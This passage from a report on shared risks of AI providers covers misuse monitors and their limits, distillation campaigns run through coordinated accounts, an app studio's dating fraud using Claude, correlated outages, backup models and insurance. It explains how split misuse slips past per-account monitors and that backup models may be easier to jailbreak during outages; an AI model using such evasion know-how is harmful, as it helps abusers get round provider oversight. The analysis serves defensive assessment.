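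The tenth policy had an exact list of the function each request would supply, which no real provider has. When it totaled the functions supplied to all customers, it stopped every task but blocked 22.3% of the matched benign requests. When it kept a separate total for each set of accounts it could link, it blocked no benign requests but stopped no misuse that came through unlinked accounts. A reference system with information about who would combine the answers stopped every task and blocked no benign requests. The deployable monitors were therefore limited more by missing information about the people behind the accounts than by how well they interpreted text.

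Sun and colleagues also calculated the best possible result for a single attempt when the provider cannot tell misusers' requests from matched benign ones. A monitor only has to block one necessary part of each task, so it should choose the part that the fewest honest customers want. But it has to block honest requests for that part as often as the misuser's. Let *D* be the number of matched benign requests for the chosen parts, added up over all tasks, and *B* the number that the monitor blocks on average. If it protects every task equally, the share of misuse that succeeds is at least

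1 − *B* / *D*.

In this collection, *D* is 1,998. The 1% limit allows about 114 blocks, so even an ideal monitor would let 1 − 114 / 1,998 ≈ 94% of the misuse succeed. Stopping all of it would require blocking 17.5% of the matched benign requests. A monitor that protected only the easiest quarter of the tasks would still have to block 2.2% of them.

Monitoring works much better if honest requests come from established, recognisable accounts and misuse comes from new ones. An ideal monitor could then stop every first attempt while blocking only about 0.8% of the matched benign requests. This advantage also shrinks with repeated attempts. The researchers calculated that 37% of the misuse would succeed with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

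The proof assumes the provider has no independent evidence of who shares the answers, but real providers often have some. The tasks and matched requests were artificial, and nobody knows how often honest customers make such requests on a real service. The experiment therefore does not predict how much misuse a particular provider misses. It does show why a monitor tested only against unrelated benign traffic, as Brown and colleagues' was, may do much worse where honest customers need the same functions.

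### What false blocks add up to

Even the limits in Sun and colleagues' test would allow many false blocks on a large service. Suppose 2% of benign requests resemble parts of a harmful task, and the monitor blocks 1% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The share of benign requests that it refuses is

0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.51%,

or 5.1 million in a billion. Of these, 4.9 million have nothing to do with any harmful task. If the same traffic also contained 1,000 harmful requests and the monitor caught them all, only about one refusal in 5,100 would be correct. Spending one minute on a human review of each refusal would take 85,000 hours.

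An agent may send 200 requests to finish one job. If refusals were independent, an honest agent would have a 64% chance of being refused at least once.

The total may also not show which users are refused most often. A monitor that blocked 22.3% of the requests that resemble harmful ones, and no others, would refuse about 4.5 million requests, fewer than the 5.1 million above. But it would refuse more than a fifth of the requests from people such as security engineers, whose legitimate work overlaps with misuse. An assessor should report both rates as well as the total.

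### How providers have connected accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its models' abilities through distillation. Its report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a typical account would not necessarily have stood out by volume.

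The prompts could look harmless too. One typical prompt was a request for the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic recognised the pattern when variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Some accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations from other firms. It detected MiniMax's campaign, the largest of the three, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

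In September, Anthropic reported further copying campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports 151 million queries linked to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total. Google reported a smaller campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

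Outsiders cannot easily check these accusations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models that began by early July 2026. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who calls distillation common practice and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology. He mainly questions Anthropic's motives and whether the copying was wrong, not whether the accounts acted together. A provider can close linked accounts without knowing which company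 is behind them.

Aggregate harm can also affect people who are not customers of the provider. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. In two weeks, these characters sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

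A provider can use evidence from outside its service to connect accounts whose requests don't reveal a link. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company linked partly because one campaign's accounts on the social network X had reposted a message generated in the other. Sun and colleagues' monitors lacked this kind of independent evidence.

### Sharing signals between companies

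One provider may see only part of a campaign. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make pictures. OpenAI's earlier report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also found that people misusing AI were increasingly combining several models.

Anthropic shared its findings about the dating apps with the other AI companies involved, and passed details to Apple and Google. It also shares technical indicators of copying campaigns with AI labs, cloud companies and authorities. These can include web domains and network addresses, so companies can often warn each other without exchanging customers' conversations. This sharing is separate from any legal duty to report incidents.

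In a September 2026 joint advisory on the copying campaigns, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) recommend that companies go further and compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and relays. They also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions used far more than one person would need.

Providers that share warnings about accounts can also spread mistakes. If five providers close a clinic's accounts because one of them wrongly suspected it, the clinic loses its main provider and its backups at the same time. Alarms at five providers are not independent evidence if they are all based on the same shared indicator. A provider could reduce this risk by treating an outside warning as a reason to examine an account, not to close it, and by recording where the warning came from and when it expires.

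### Identity checks, account costs and limits on outputs

Monitors need reliable links between accounts, so providers can require customers to prove who they are. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts used most. These checks also affect honest students, researchers and small firms, some of whom may lack the required documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. They also do not stop someone who uses a verified customer's stolen credentials, which Anthropic says happens often. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as one option. For example, such a credential could prove that a person has only one account without revealing a name.

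Anthropic argues that filters cannot reliably distinguish legitimate researchers in advanced biology from dangerous ones, because both may ask the same questions. It therefore favours giving only verified users access to the most sensitive abilities and keeping enough data to identify misuse. This limits the strictest checks to a small group, but the provider must decide which institutions count as legitimate.

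Providers could also make new accounts more expensive. At $10 each, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would have cost $240,000, or 1.5 cents per exchange, which a large AI company could easily afford. The fraudster with 300 accounts would pay $10 for each reminder. Faster detection makes the same charge more effective. If Anthropic had closed each account after 50 exchanges, the copying campaigns would have needed 320,000 accounts, at a cost of 20 cents per exchange. But a charge also deters people with little money, and attackers can use stolen payment cards to shift the cost to the cards' owners.

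Limits on outputs can work even if the provider never finds out which accounts belong together. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Protecting hidden reasoning would not stop the dating apps, whose operators needed only ordinary replies. For agents, providers can restrict the available tools or run code in a sandbox, but this also makes the agents less useful to honest users.

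The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to customers suspected of copying the model, so that the answers are less useful as training material. A hospital that the monitor wrongly suspected would get altered answers without warning. It would not know to appeal, as it could after a refusal, and its engineers might spend weeks looking for a fault in their own application.

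## Preparing for outages that hit many applications at once

An outage can cut off all of a provider's customers, whereas a wrongly closed account affects only one. On 3 September 2026, the competing services ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Outages at any one of them are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

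The table below gives the main events in UTC, seven hours ahead of California. Anthropic's status entries come from Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026), which lists them minute by minute. The starting times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The times for OpenAI come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status record.

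| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Several Claude models begin to return more errors |
| 13:30 | Grok begins to fail |
| 13:41 | Anthropic identifies the cause of its errors |
| 14:43 | A routing error begins to block some users of ChatGPT and Codex |
| 15:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error, but more errors follow later |
| 15:25 | Claude partly recovers |
| 16:16 | The effects on Claude end |
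| 16:55 | OpenAI closes its incident |
| 17:07 | Grok recovers |

Grok's outage was the longest, at 3 hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts the end of OpenAI's incident 40 minutes earlier, at 16:15. Using either end time, the three incidents overlapped for about an hour and a half, though ChatGPT may have worked for part of that period.

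Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, reported failures in the interfaces that other companies' applications use, while OpenAI reported problems with ChatGPT and Codex. An application that used Claude with an OpenAI model as backup may therefore have kept working, but a person who switched from Claude's website to ChatGPT could easily have run into problems there too.

### What is known about the causes

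Bell (2026), in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, reported that SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic rents computing power from the same company. SpaceXAI owns the chips in that Memphis data centre and Anthropic uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). According to a securities filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic also has access to capacity in a second centre, Colossus II, and pays $1.25 billion a month in total.

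One fault in Memphis could therefore have hit both Grok and Claude. But Anthropic mentioned only an "infrastructure issue", without naming a supplier, and it also runs Claude on other companies' machines. Its smallest model, Haiku, seemed unaffected, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down* (2026). The loss of one group of machines could explain that, but so could a software fault that affected only the larger models.

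There is less reason to connect OpenAI's outage with the other two. It began more than an hour later, and OpenAI attributed it to a routing error. ITPro found no proof that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, as some people suggested. Others blamed Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, but Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft reported a major cloud failure. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google's records showed no incident.

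OpenAI's incident could reasonably have overlapped with Claude's outage by coincidence. The Next Web (2026) counted roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in about nine months, or 18 a month. If they began at random times, the chance of at least one beginning during Claude's outage of nearly three hours would be about 7%. Most of the 166 were presumably small, but OpenAI classed this one as minor too.

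The Claude and Grok outages began seven minutes apart, which is harder to explain by chance. If Grok also had 18 incidents a month, the chance of one beginning within seven minutes before or after a given Claude incident would be about 0.6%. This doesn't prove a common cause, because if Claude had 18 incidents a month as well, a coincidence that close would still happen about every nine months, though rarely between two outages this long.

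### Outages with a published cause

OpenAI had a longer outage on 23 July 2026, and this time it explained the cause. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its infrastructure suppliers was doing routine network maintenance when the supplier's maintenance system mistakenly included extra devices. Some of these carried traffic into and out of whole regions, and the system removed the routes that this traffic needed. As a result, OpenAI's services could no longer reach other services they depended on.

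After about an hour, OpenAI's engineers began to move traffic away from the affected region. The supplier then reversed the change and connections recovered. But the supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, switched on in more regions and discarded legitimate traffic, causing a second wave of errors. Everything was working again 6 hours and 42 minutes after the first failure.

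An assessor can conclude from this account that the fault could have reached any other AI service that used the same part of the supplier's network, and that a backup in another region would probably have survived the first wave but not necessarily the second. The phrase "infrastructure issue" would not support either conclusion.

The cause of an outage also determines which backup would have helped. On 25 July, OpenAI had another outage because it had installed an incompatible configuration. That kind of fault cannot spread to a competitor, so a competitor's model could have served as a backup. On 18 November 2025, a networking supplier's faulty configuration blocked OpenAI's websites for about three hours, but the mobile apps and the interface for other applications kept working, according to OpenAI (2025). People who couldn't reach the ChatGPT website could use the mobile app instead.

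Two copies of a component within one provider can also fail together. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an older incident in which maintenance on a database made both of its read-only copies fail at once. At the peak, 75% of ChatGPT requests failed.

### Why user reports do not measure downtime

Figures from Ookla, which owns the outage-reporting website Downdetector, appear to show a steep rise in disruption. The analysis, summarised in Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), covers 471 days of reports from US users, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a day as severely disrupted for a service if that service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports.

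The combined number of such days for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

Claude's figure does not mean that it was down for 39 days out of 90, because one bad hour can produce enough reports for a whole day to count. Comparing each day with the median also makes a growing service look worse. Claude received almost no reports until the middle of July 2025, which is about 195 of the 471 days. If those were its quietest days, the median day was the 41st quietest of the remaining 276, so about 85% of the later days had more reports than the median. When a service gains many users, its daily reports can exceed ten times such a low median even if it is no less reliable.

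The same rule misses large disruptions at services that were already popular. A day with 19,000 reports does not count as severe for a service with a median of 2,000, but a day with 201 does for a service with a median of 20. ChatGPT had only two severe days in early 2026, yet it had four of the five days with the most reports among the AI services in the whole data set, including one with about 68,000.

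Still, Claude does not account for the whole increase. The other three services had 12 severe days in the first quarter of 2026, compared with at most 6 in the same quarter of 2025. That suggests more frequent trouble, more users or both, but the reports do not show which. They also miss many of the applications that matter to an assessor. For example, a patient whose clinic's booking assistant stops working will probably complain to the clinic rather than report the model behind it to Downdetector.

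Providers' status pages are closer to a measure of downtime, but they average over many customers. OpenAI's *Users in APAC region may face increased error in ChatGPT* (2026) includes a warning that availability for individual customers may vary with their subscription, model and features. An organisation can get better figures by sending a short test request through each of its routes every minute and recording whether a usable answer arrives in time. It can then measure joint downtime directly by adding up the times when all routes fail together. But a year without a joint failure proves little, because if such failures happen at random once every two years on average, the chance of having none in a year is 61%.

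### What a second provider is worth

In the hospital example, each of the two providers was down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If their outages were independent, both would be down at the same time for only about 13 minutes a year.

Suppose a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a common cause that stops both at once. This shared downtime is 0.0005 of the year, or about 4.4 hours. Each provider's remaining downtime is 0.0045 of the year, and chance overlap adds 0.0045² × 8,760 hours, or about 11 minutes. Both providers are therefore down together for about 4.6 hours a year, 21 times as long as with independent outages.

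More generally, if each provider is down for a fraction *q* of the time, and a share *β* of this downtime has a common cause, both are down together for a fraction

*β* *q* + [(1 − *β*) *q*]²

of the time. The first term dominates even when *β* is small. One shared outage of 13 minutes a year is enough to double the independent figure. On 3 September, the incidents at Claude and Grok overlapped for 2 hours and 46 minutes, as much joint downtime as independence would predict for more than 12 years.

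The second provider is still worth adding, since it reduces the downtime from 44 hours to 4.6. A third one that shares the common cause could save at most another 11 minutes. Halving the downtime from the common cause, perhaps by choosing a backup on a different cloud, would save more than two hours.

A tenth is only an assumed value for *β*, and providers rarely publish enough to estimate it. If the network failure of 23 July had stopped two such providers for its full length, it would have accounted for about 15% of each one's yearly downtime. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without clear causes, companies cannot judge how likely such failures are to recur.

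The calculation also assumes that every switch works and takes no time. Suppose that outages last an hour on average, that an application needs five minutes to notice one and change providers, and that one switch in 20 fails. Switching delays then add about 3.1 hours of downtime a year and failed switches add about 2 hours, bringing the total to nearly 10 hours. In this example, imperfect switching adds slightly more downtime than common causes do.

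### Choosing a backup

According to Cornelißen, a useful backup runs on different infrastructure, has been tested beforehand, and can be switched to without changing the program. The last is easy to arrange. If the provider's address is in a settings file instead of the code, an engineer can change it within minutes, without releasing a new version of the application during the outage.

Checking the infrastructure takes more work. The assessor can use the dependency map to see whether the two routes share a cloud, relay, network supplier or login service. The map should also include the program that switches traffic between the routes, because a program running on cloud X cannot redirect traffic after cloud X has failed.

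A cheaper option is another model from the same provider. Haiku could apparently have taken over simple work from the larger Claude models on 3 September. The same model on another company's cloud is also useful, because the application's instructions will probably work there unchanged. Neither option protects against a fault that affects everything the provider runs.

The most independent backup is a smaller model on the organisation's own hardware. Cornelißen argues that such models are good enough for summaries, code completion and most everyday work. Notebookcheck (2026) agrees that they cannot match the large hosted models, but considers them more useful than a second subscription when a provider is unreachable. A hospital would still have to buy and maintain machines it rarely needs, and a local model that can summarise a letter may fail at a long agent task. Cornelißen thinks three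 hours of outage justify spending an hour working out which processes stop when the service does, but not rebuilding everything.

### How failed traffic can overload the next provider

A backup provider can be overloaded if too many customers have chosen it. Suppose providers A and B can each answer 1,000 requests a second, and each normally receives 600. If A fails and all its customers switch to B, B receives 1,200 requests a second and has to reject 200 of them.

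Retries make this worse. If every application immediately retries each rejected request up to twice, B receives about 2,220 requests a second instead of 1,200. It still completes at most 1,000 of them, and fewer if rejecting the rest also takes work. B's own customers, who had no outage, see failures too.

Retries can multiply unintentionally when several pieces of software along a request's path each retry it. If the application, its library and its relay each make up to three attempts, one question from a patient can become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to the provider.

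There is little public evidence on how much traffic moves between providers during outages. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports more activity at rival services during a ChatGPT outage, but gives no figures. The effect of overload is better documented. In one older outage, OpenAI received far more requests than on any earlier day, and machines in its routing layer ran out of memory. As these machines dropped out, the remaining ones could not handle the load, and the service could not recover by itself. Engineers had to limit incoming traffic, restart the service and raise the traffic slowly.

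Customers can reduce the danger with three rules for retries. Only one component on a request's path should retry it. The wait before each retry should be longer than the last and partly random, so that thousands of applications don't all retry in the same second. An application should also limit its retries to a small share of its normal traffic. With a limit of 10%, B in the example would receive at most 1,320 requests a second. If most attempts still fail, the application should stop sending requests for a while, except for an occasional one to test the provider.

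Applications can't always rely on error messages to decide how to respond to an outage. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly rejected requests from Codex with the code that means "too many requests" (OpenAI, 2026). An application that relied on this code would have slowed down and waited for its own limit to reset, when it should have switched providers.

Retries can also repeat an action. If a booking assistant makes an appointment but the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt may book a duplicate. Each action therefore needs a unique number so the booking system can recognise and ignore a repeat.

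Providers benefit from knowing who plans to switch to them. A customer can pay B to reserve capacity for an emergency, but B can honor all its reservations at once only if it has enough machines for every customer who made one. In the example, B would need 20% more capacity to take over from A completely.

### When the backup model behaves differently

An application's instructions usually suit one model. Another model may interpret them differently, return an answer the application cannot process, or call a different tool. These faults can be harder to notice than an outage. The routing error at Anthropic in August 2025 degraded answers for weeks while the service stayed available, and a simple availability test would have recorded those answers as successes.

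The organisation should give its main and backup models the same set of typical requests before an outage and compare the results. For a dental clinic, these might include an appointment change, a question about medicine and a message in another language. The organisation has to repeat the test whenever either model or the instructions change.

The backup model may also have weaker safeguards. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 was much easier to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5, so an application that switches from Claude to Grok during an outage becomes easier to misuse until it switches back. A local model may have no filters around it. An attacker could wait for an outage or try to cause one, for instance by exploiting a fault that lets one customer block others. This risk is inferred from the differences between the models rather than from a known attack.

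One remedy is to give the application less authority while it uses the backup. The clinic's assistant could still answer questions about free slots but leave cancellations to the staff. The application's own filters keep working after a switch unless they call the failed model.

### Queues and work by hand

Much work can wait until an outage ends. Suppose a hospital produces 60 letters an hour and its application can write up to 90. After a three-hour outage, 180 letters are waiting. The application clears 30 of them an hour on top of the new ones, so the backlog lasts another six hours. If it could write only 65 an hour, the backlog would last 36 hours.

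Each item in the queue needs a time limit, because a reminder that arrives after the appointment is useless. The application should also release the queue gradually, because thousands of customers sending their backlogs at once could overload a provider again just as it recovers. On 4 March 2026, one of OpenAI's internal systems ran a large batch of waiting tasks at once, which reduced the capacity available for its models for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

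Some work needs a manual procedure because a patient with severe pain cannot wait in a queue. The clinic could print the day's free appointments every morning and keep a telephone line open. If the assistant handles 60 requests an hour and a receptionist can handle 12, the clinic would need five receptionists to replace it. Two receptionists could handle only 24 an hour, so a clinic with two has to decide in advance which requests come first.

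Manual procedures matter even more when nobody knows how long an interruption will last. Access can also end because of a decision rather than a fault. In TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, Ben Lipczynski, a director at Origina, points to organisations that suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models because of an outside decision. Retrying requests doesn't help in such a case, and queued requests keep accumulating.

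### Live drills

An untested plan may fail for trivial reasons, such as an expired password for the backup provider. In a *live drill*, the organisation cuts the connection to its main provider at a quiet hour, with someone ready to restore it. It then measures how long the application takes to detect the outage and to switch providers, and how many requests it completes correctly.

A complete outage is the easiest case to handle. Providers often answer slowly or fail for only some requests, and an application that reacts only to a complete failure may never switch to the backup. Drills should include these cases and one where both providers are down and staff have to work by hand. They should also test the return to the main provider, since some Codex users had to pair their mobile devices again after the outage of 3 September.

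Drills reveal common faults quickly but can easily miss rare ones. If 12 monthly drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

A drill by one customer also cannot show whether the backup provider has enough capacity for everyone, because one customer's traffic is too small to matter. Providers can test part of this themselves. After the July outage, OpenAI planned more exercises that remove traffic from one region and force services to switch to others. Testing the loss of a whole provider would require several large customers to move to their backups at the same time, in steps small enough to stop before the backup provider's other customers notice. A regulator that already oversees a sector, such as banking, could organise this more easily than any single customer.

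## Estimating losses that reach many organisations at once

To judge whether large drills and spare capacity are worth paying for, a regulator or insurer needs to know how much a shared failure would cost all the affected organisations together.

### From a shared component to a total

The assessor picks a component from the dependency map, such as a provider, and defines a failure precisely enough to estimate its cost, for example "provider A returns no usable answers for 24 hours" rather than "provider A has problems". Data theft and wrong answers need their own scenarios, because their cost depends more on how long they go unnoticed than on how long the service is down.

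The assessor then lists the customers who would be affected and estimates what each would lose. For an outage, a rough formula is

loss = hourly cost × (length of the outage − hours the organisation can manage without the service) + one-off costs.

A firm that can manage without the service for four hours and then loses $5,000 an hour would lose 20 × $5,000 = $100,000 in a 24-hour outage, if it has no one-off costs.

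The hourly cost may rise as an outage continues. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described in a speech how this could happen at banks. An outage can interrupt payments and stop a bank from delivering collateral, the assets it pledges as security. Worried customers may then withdraw their money. One bank's missed payment also leaves another bank short, so adding up separate estimates for each bank can understate the total loss.

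The total can also be too high. If a shop cannot take orders, some of its customers will buy elsewhere or come back the next day. An insurer may still have to pay the shop for its lost sales, but a regulator estimating the harm to the whole economy should subtract the sales that other shops gained.

Finally, the assessor adds the losses and states which failures can happen together. This last assumption can matter more than all the others.

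### Ten thousand customers and three providers

Suppose 10,000 customers use three providers, with 50% at A, 30% at B and 20% at C. Each provider has a 2% chance per year of a severe failure, which costs each of its customers $100,000. A failure at A therefore costs $500 million, one at B $300 million and one at C $200 million. The expected loss is

0.02 × ($500 million + $300 million + $200 million) = $20 million a year.

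No actual year looks like this. If the providers fail independently, about 94% of years (0.98³) have no severe failure, and the rest cost at least $200 million each. A common measure of a bad year is the loss reached or exceeded in one year out of 200 (0.5%). EU rules use this level to set how much capital insurers must hold.

| Yearly loss of at least | Probability | About one year in |
|---|---|---|
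| $200 million | 5.9% | 17 |
| $300 million | 4.0% | 25 |
| $500 million | 2.0% | 49 |
| $700 million | 0.08% | 1,260 |
| $800 million | 0.04% | 2,500 |
| $1 billion | 0.0008% | 125,000 |

The largest loss with a probability of at least 0.5% is $500 million, so this is the one-in-200 loss.

If each customer instead had its own independent 2% chance of failure, an average of 200 would fail each year, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. A one-in-200 year would have about 236 failures, about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and would cost about $24 million. The expected loss is $20 million in both cases, but a one-in-200 year costs about 21 times as much when customers share providers.

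The one-in-200 loss also depends on the size of the largest provider. It would fall from $500 million to about $333 million if the customers were split equally among the providers.

### When the providers share a cloud

Now suppose some of the providers run on the same cloud, which has a 1% chance per year of a failure that stops all of them. Each of these providers also has about a 1% chance of failing for its own reasons, so its total risk is still 2% and the expected loss is still $20 million.

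| Providers on the shared cloud | One-in-200 loss | Average loss in the worst 0.5% of years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $540 million |
| B and C | $500 million | $540 million |
| A and B | $800 million | $808 million |
| A, B and C | $1 billion | $1 billion |

When only B and C share the cloud, neither measure changes, because B and C together are only as large as A. But the chance of losing at least $500 million in a year rises from 2% to 3%.

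A tiny change in the assumptions can also make the one-in-200 loss jump. If all three providers share a cloud with a 0.4% chance of failure, the one-in-200 loss is still $500 million. At 0.5% it doubles to $1 billion, although nobody could measure such a small difference in risk. The average loss in the worst 0.5% of years is already about $926 million at 0.4%, so it gives earlier warning. An assessor should therefore report both measures.

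### Why insurers exclude shared failures

An insurer that covered all 10,000 customers would have to charge each at least $2,000 a year, the expected loss. It would also need a reserve for bad years. If customers failed independently, a reserve of about $4 million on top of the premiums would cover the one-in-200-year loss. If they shared three independent providers, the insurer would need $480 million, or $48,000 per customer. If its investors expect to earn 10% a year on the reserve, the premium would be about $2,040 in the first case and $6,800 in the second. It would be $11,800 if all three providers ran on one cloud. Many customers would refuse to pay that, and the insurer may prefer not to offer the cover.

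In late 2025, the insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate policies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that Berkley's proposal would exclude claims resulting from any use of AI. The Marketing AI Institute adds that this includes products that merely incorporate AI tools, so the exclusion could apply to a dental clinic that bought a booking assistant without knowing which model it used.

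The insurers worry most that many claims could arrive together. *AI is too risky to insure* cites the insurance broker Aon's view that insurers can absorb a single loss of $400 million but not thousands of losses at once. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Chubb covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents, in which the failure of one model affects many clients at the same time. In the three-provider example, such a policy would pay if one customer's own application failed, but probably not if provider A failed.

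So far, this worry is based more on reasoning than on experience. The best-known incidents that accompanied the insurers' requests were separate losses, such as a $110 million lawsuit over a false statement by Google's AI and a $25 million fraud that used a digitally cloned chief executive. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers also cite the opacity of AI systems and the difficulty of modelling losses as reasons for caution.

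Customers may not notice that they have lost cover. Fenwick warns that in 2026 renewals the change may appear in a definition or an application question instead of a clearly labelled exclusion. Some insurers have raised premiums or excluded tools from other companies.

Insurance for AI failures is still available. The National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes an AI-specific policy from the start-up Armilla and the insurance market Lloyd's, and argues that exclusions have encouraged such products. But a customer has to check whether a policy covers a failure at the customer's provider and whether it limits the total paid for one event.

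*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should promote better risk management instead of excluding AI from their policies. This would help most with failures that customers can prevent themselves. It could also reduce shared losses if insurers charged less to customers with a tested backup on a different cloud. An exclusion doesn't reduce the loss but shifts it to the customers. In the example, 5,000 organisations would each have to cover $100,000 at the same time.

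### What financial supervisors have found

Financial supervisors have studied these shared risks in more detail than most authorities. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) was written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. It compares 11 features of AI with five known sources of financial crises, such as heavy borrowing and a lack of substitutes for a critical service. Concentration among AI providers and the use of similar models each contributed to four of the five. The comparison shows how harm could spread but does not estimate how much harm to expect.

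Cecchetti and colleagues also identify a gap in existing stress tests of how one bank's failure would affect others. These tests usually track what banks owe each other. Two banks that have never lent to each other can still lose money on the same day because they use the same faulty model, and the tests do not capture this well.

The researchers think that existing regulatory tools, with some recalibration, are probably sufficient. But they write that provider concentration and the use of similar models may require fundamental changes beyond the current rules for banks. The second point seems more relevant to shared services, because holding more capital helps a bank survive a larger loss but doesn't make its provider less likely to fail.

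They also warn that insurers could create a new concentration of risk by selling protection against AI failures. If one insurer covered most of A's customers, A's failure could bankrupt the insurer and leave its other policyholders without cover.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published a study of AI in 2024 that Cecchetti and colleagues drew on for their list. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the board's chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, told the G20 countries in August that the risks of the most advanced AI would cross national borders. Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability* reports that Canadian securities regulators warned that heavy reliance on a few models could make markets more volatile and assets harder to sell.

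The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI during 2026. In the Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), its Financial Policy Committee warned that advanced AI helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. Firms therefore have to install fixes more often, and badly managed fixes can themselves cause outages. In November, the Bank added that AI was deepening the connections between financial firms through common technologies and providers. UK Finance, the banking industry's association, notes that the committee's concerns include precautionary shutdowns of a shared service, which a scenario covering only accidental faults would miss.

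According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also warned that AI agents responding to similar information at different institutions could increase price swings and shortages of cash. Ross and colleagues found something similar in their simulated market, where the same false commentary misled all the model traders.

### Powers over technology suppliers

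Supervisors usually have authority over banks but not over the banks' suppliers. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that the EU authorities responsible for the stability of the whole financial system cannot regulate AI providers, because these are not financial institutions and most are based outside the EU.

Britain and the EU have created exceptions for critical suppliers. In Britain, the Treasury decides which companies to designate, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee them jointly. Oversight of the four cloud companies designated so far began on 13 July 2026. The regulators can demand information, assess the companies' resilience, and make and enforce rules. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists further powers, including scenario tests and reviews by outside specialists.

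These powers apply only to critical services for the financial sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. A hospital on the same cloud might benefit from better safeguards, but the regulators do not act on its behalf. Banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

The FCA's list includes no specialist model developer, so regulators in the example could have powers over the shared cloud, but not over provider A if its own software fault stopped the service. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports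 that, after the first four designations, the committee said specific AI firms might also need to be designated. The law does not limit the number of designations.

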